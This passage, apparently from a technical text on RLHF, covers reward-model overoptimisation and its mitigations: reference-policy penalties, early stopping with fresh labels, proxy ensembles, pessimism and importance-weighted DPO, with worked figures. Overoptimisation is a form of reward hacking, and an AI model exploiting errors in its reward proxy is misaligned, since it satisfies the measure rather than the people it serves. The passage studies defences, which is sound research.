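The limit also works only if the reference policy is worth staying close to. A language model that has already learned to write sensible answers is a suitable reference. A robot that learns from scratch starts with random movements, and a penalty for moving away from them would prevent it from learning. DFA has no reference policy. A developer could add one trained on human demonstrations, but the penalty would then make it harder for the robot to improve on the demonstrators.

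Early stopping based on fresh human labels directly checks whether people prefer the newer policy, but it takes many labels. If people prefer an earlier version of the policy to the current one in 53% of comparisons, about 1,100 comparisons are needed before that three-point margin over 50% is as large as two standard errors. At a dollar or more per label, frequent checks get expensive.

The labels used to evaluate the chosen version must also be new, because picking the top scorer from many versions favours those whose scores were raised by label errors. If a developer rates 20 equally good versions with 1,000 separate labels each, the top scorer will look about three percentage points better than it is. Rating that version again with new labels would remove the overestimate.

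Ensembles reduce errors that differ from one proxy to the next. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the earlier design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In one set of experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

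When the policy kept the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance prevented overoptimisation, with or without added label noise. Using the plain average prevented it only when the labels were clean. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. With an ensemble, however, the developer has to train five proxies and run all of them on every answer.

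All five proxies learned from the same reversed labels, so the benefit must have come from differences in how they fitted the data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average approaches one trained on the proxies' expected score. Growing the ensemble therefore averages out independent errors but leaves any error that all the proxies share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the labels. In the bell-curve example, if half the variance of each proxy's error is shared, averaging five proxies raises the real part of the gain from 50% to 62.5%, and adding more cannot raise it above 67%.

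Taking the lowest score and penalising variance are both forms of pessimism, which treats uncertain options as worse than they look. As with twin critics, the policy may then reject good actions only because they are unfamiliar.

Pessimism can also reverse a label that every critic agrees on. In the earlier example, all four critics ranked the coffee robot's fast movement above the slow one, but their values for the fast movement varied slightly more. Subtracting more than about 1.5 times the variance from each average would therefore reverse the ranking. Measuring the uncertainty in the gap between the two values avoids this.

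DPO-type methods can use importance sampling, which gives more weight to labelled pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

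and cap the weight so that a few pairs can't dominate. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, which would set a minimum instead, but the text describes a maximum.) If training has halved the probability of both answers, the pair keeps a quarter of its weight. If it has cut both to a tenth, the pair keeps a hundredth. As the policy moves away from the labelled answers, the labels lose influence and training gradually stops by itself.

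The team tested this on summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, using a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. Under a weak penalty, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Weighted DPO kept improving or held steady over two passes and settled at a KL of about 30. In dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, weighted DPO won 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

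This weighting keeps the policy from drifting further, but it may also stop the policy from learning from labels that would correct it. Suppose biased synthetic labels have cut the probability of a good answer to a twentieth of its reference value and doubled that of a bad one. A human label that prefers the good answer then has a weight of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so its correction is a tenth as strong as it would be without the weighting.
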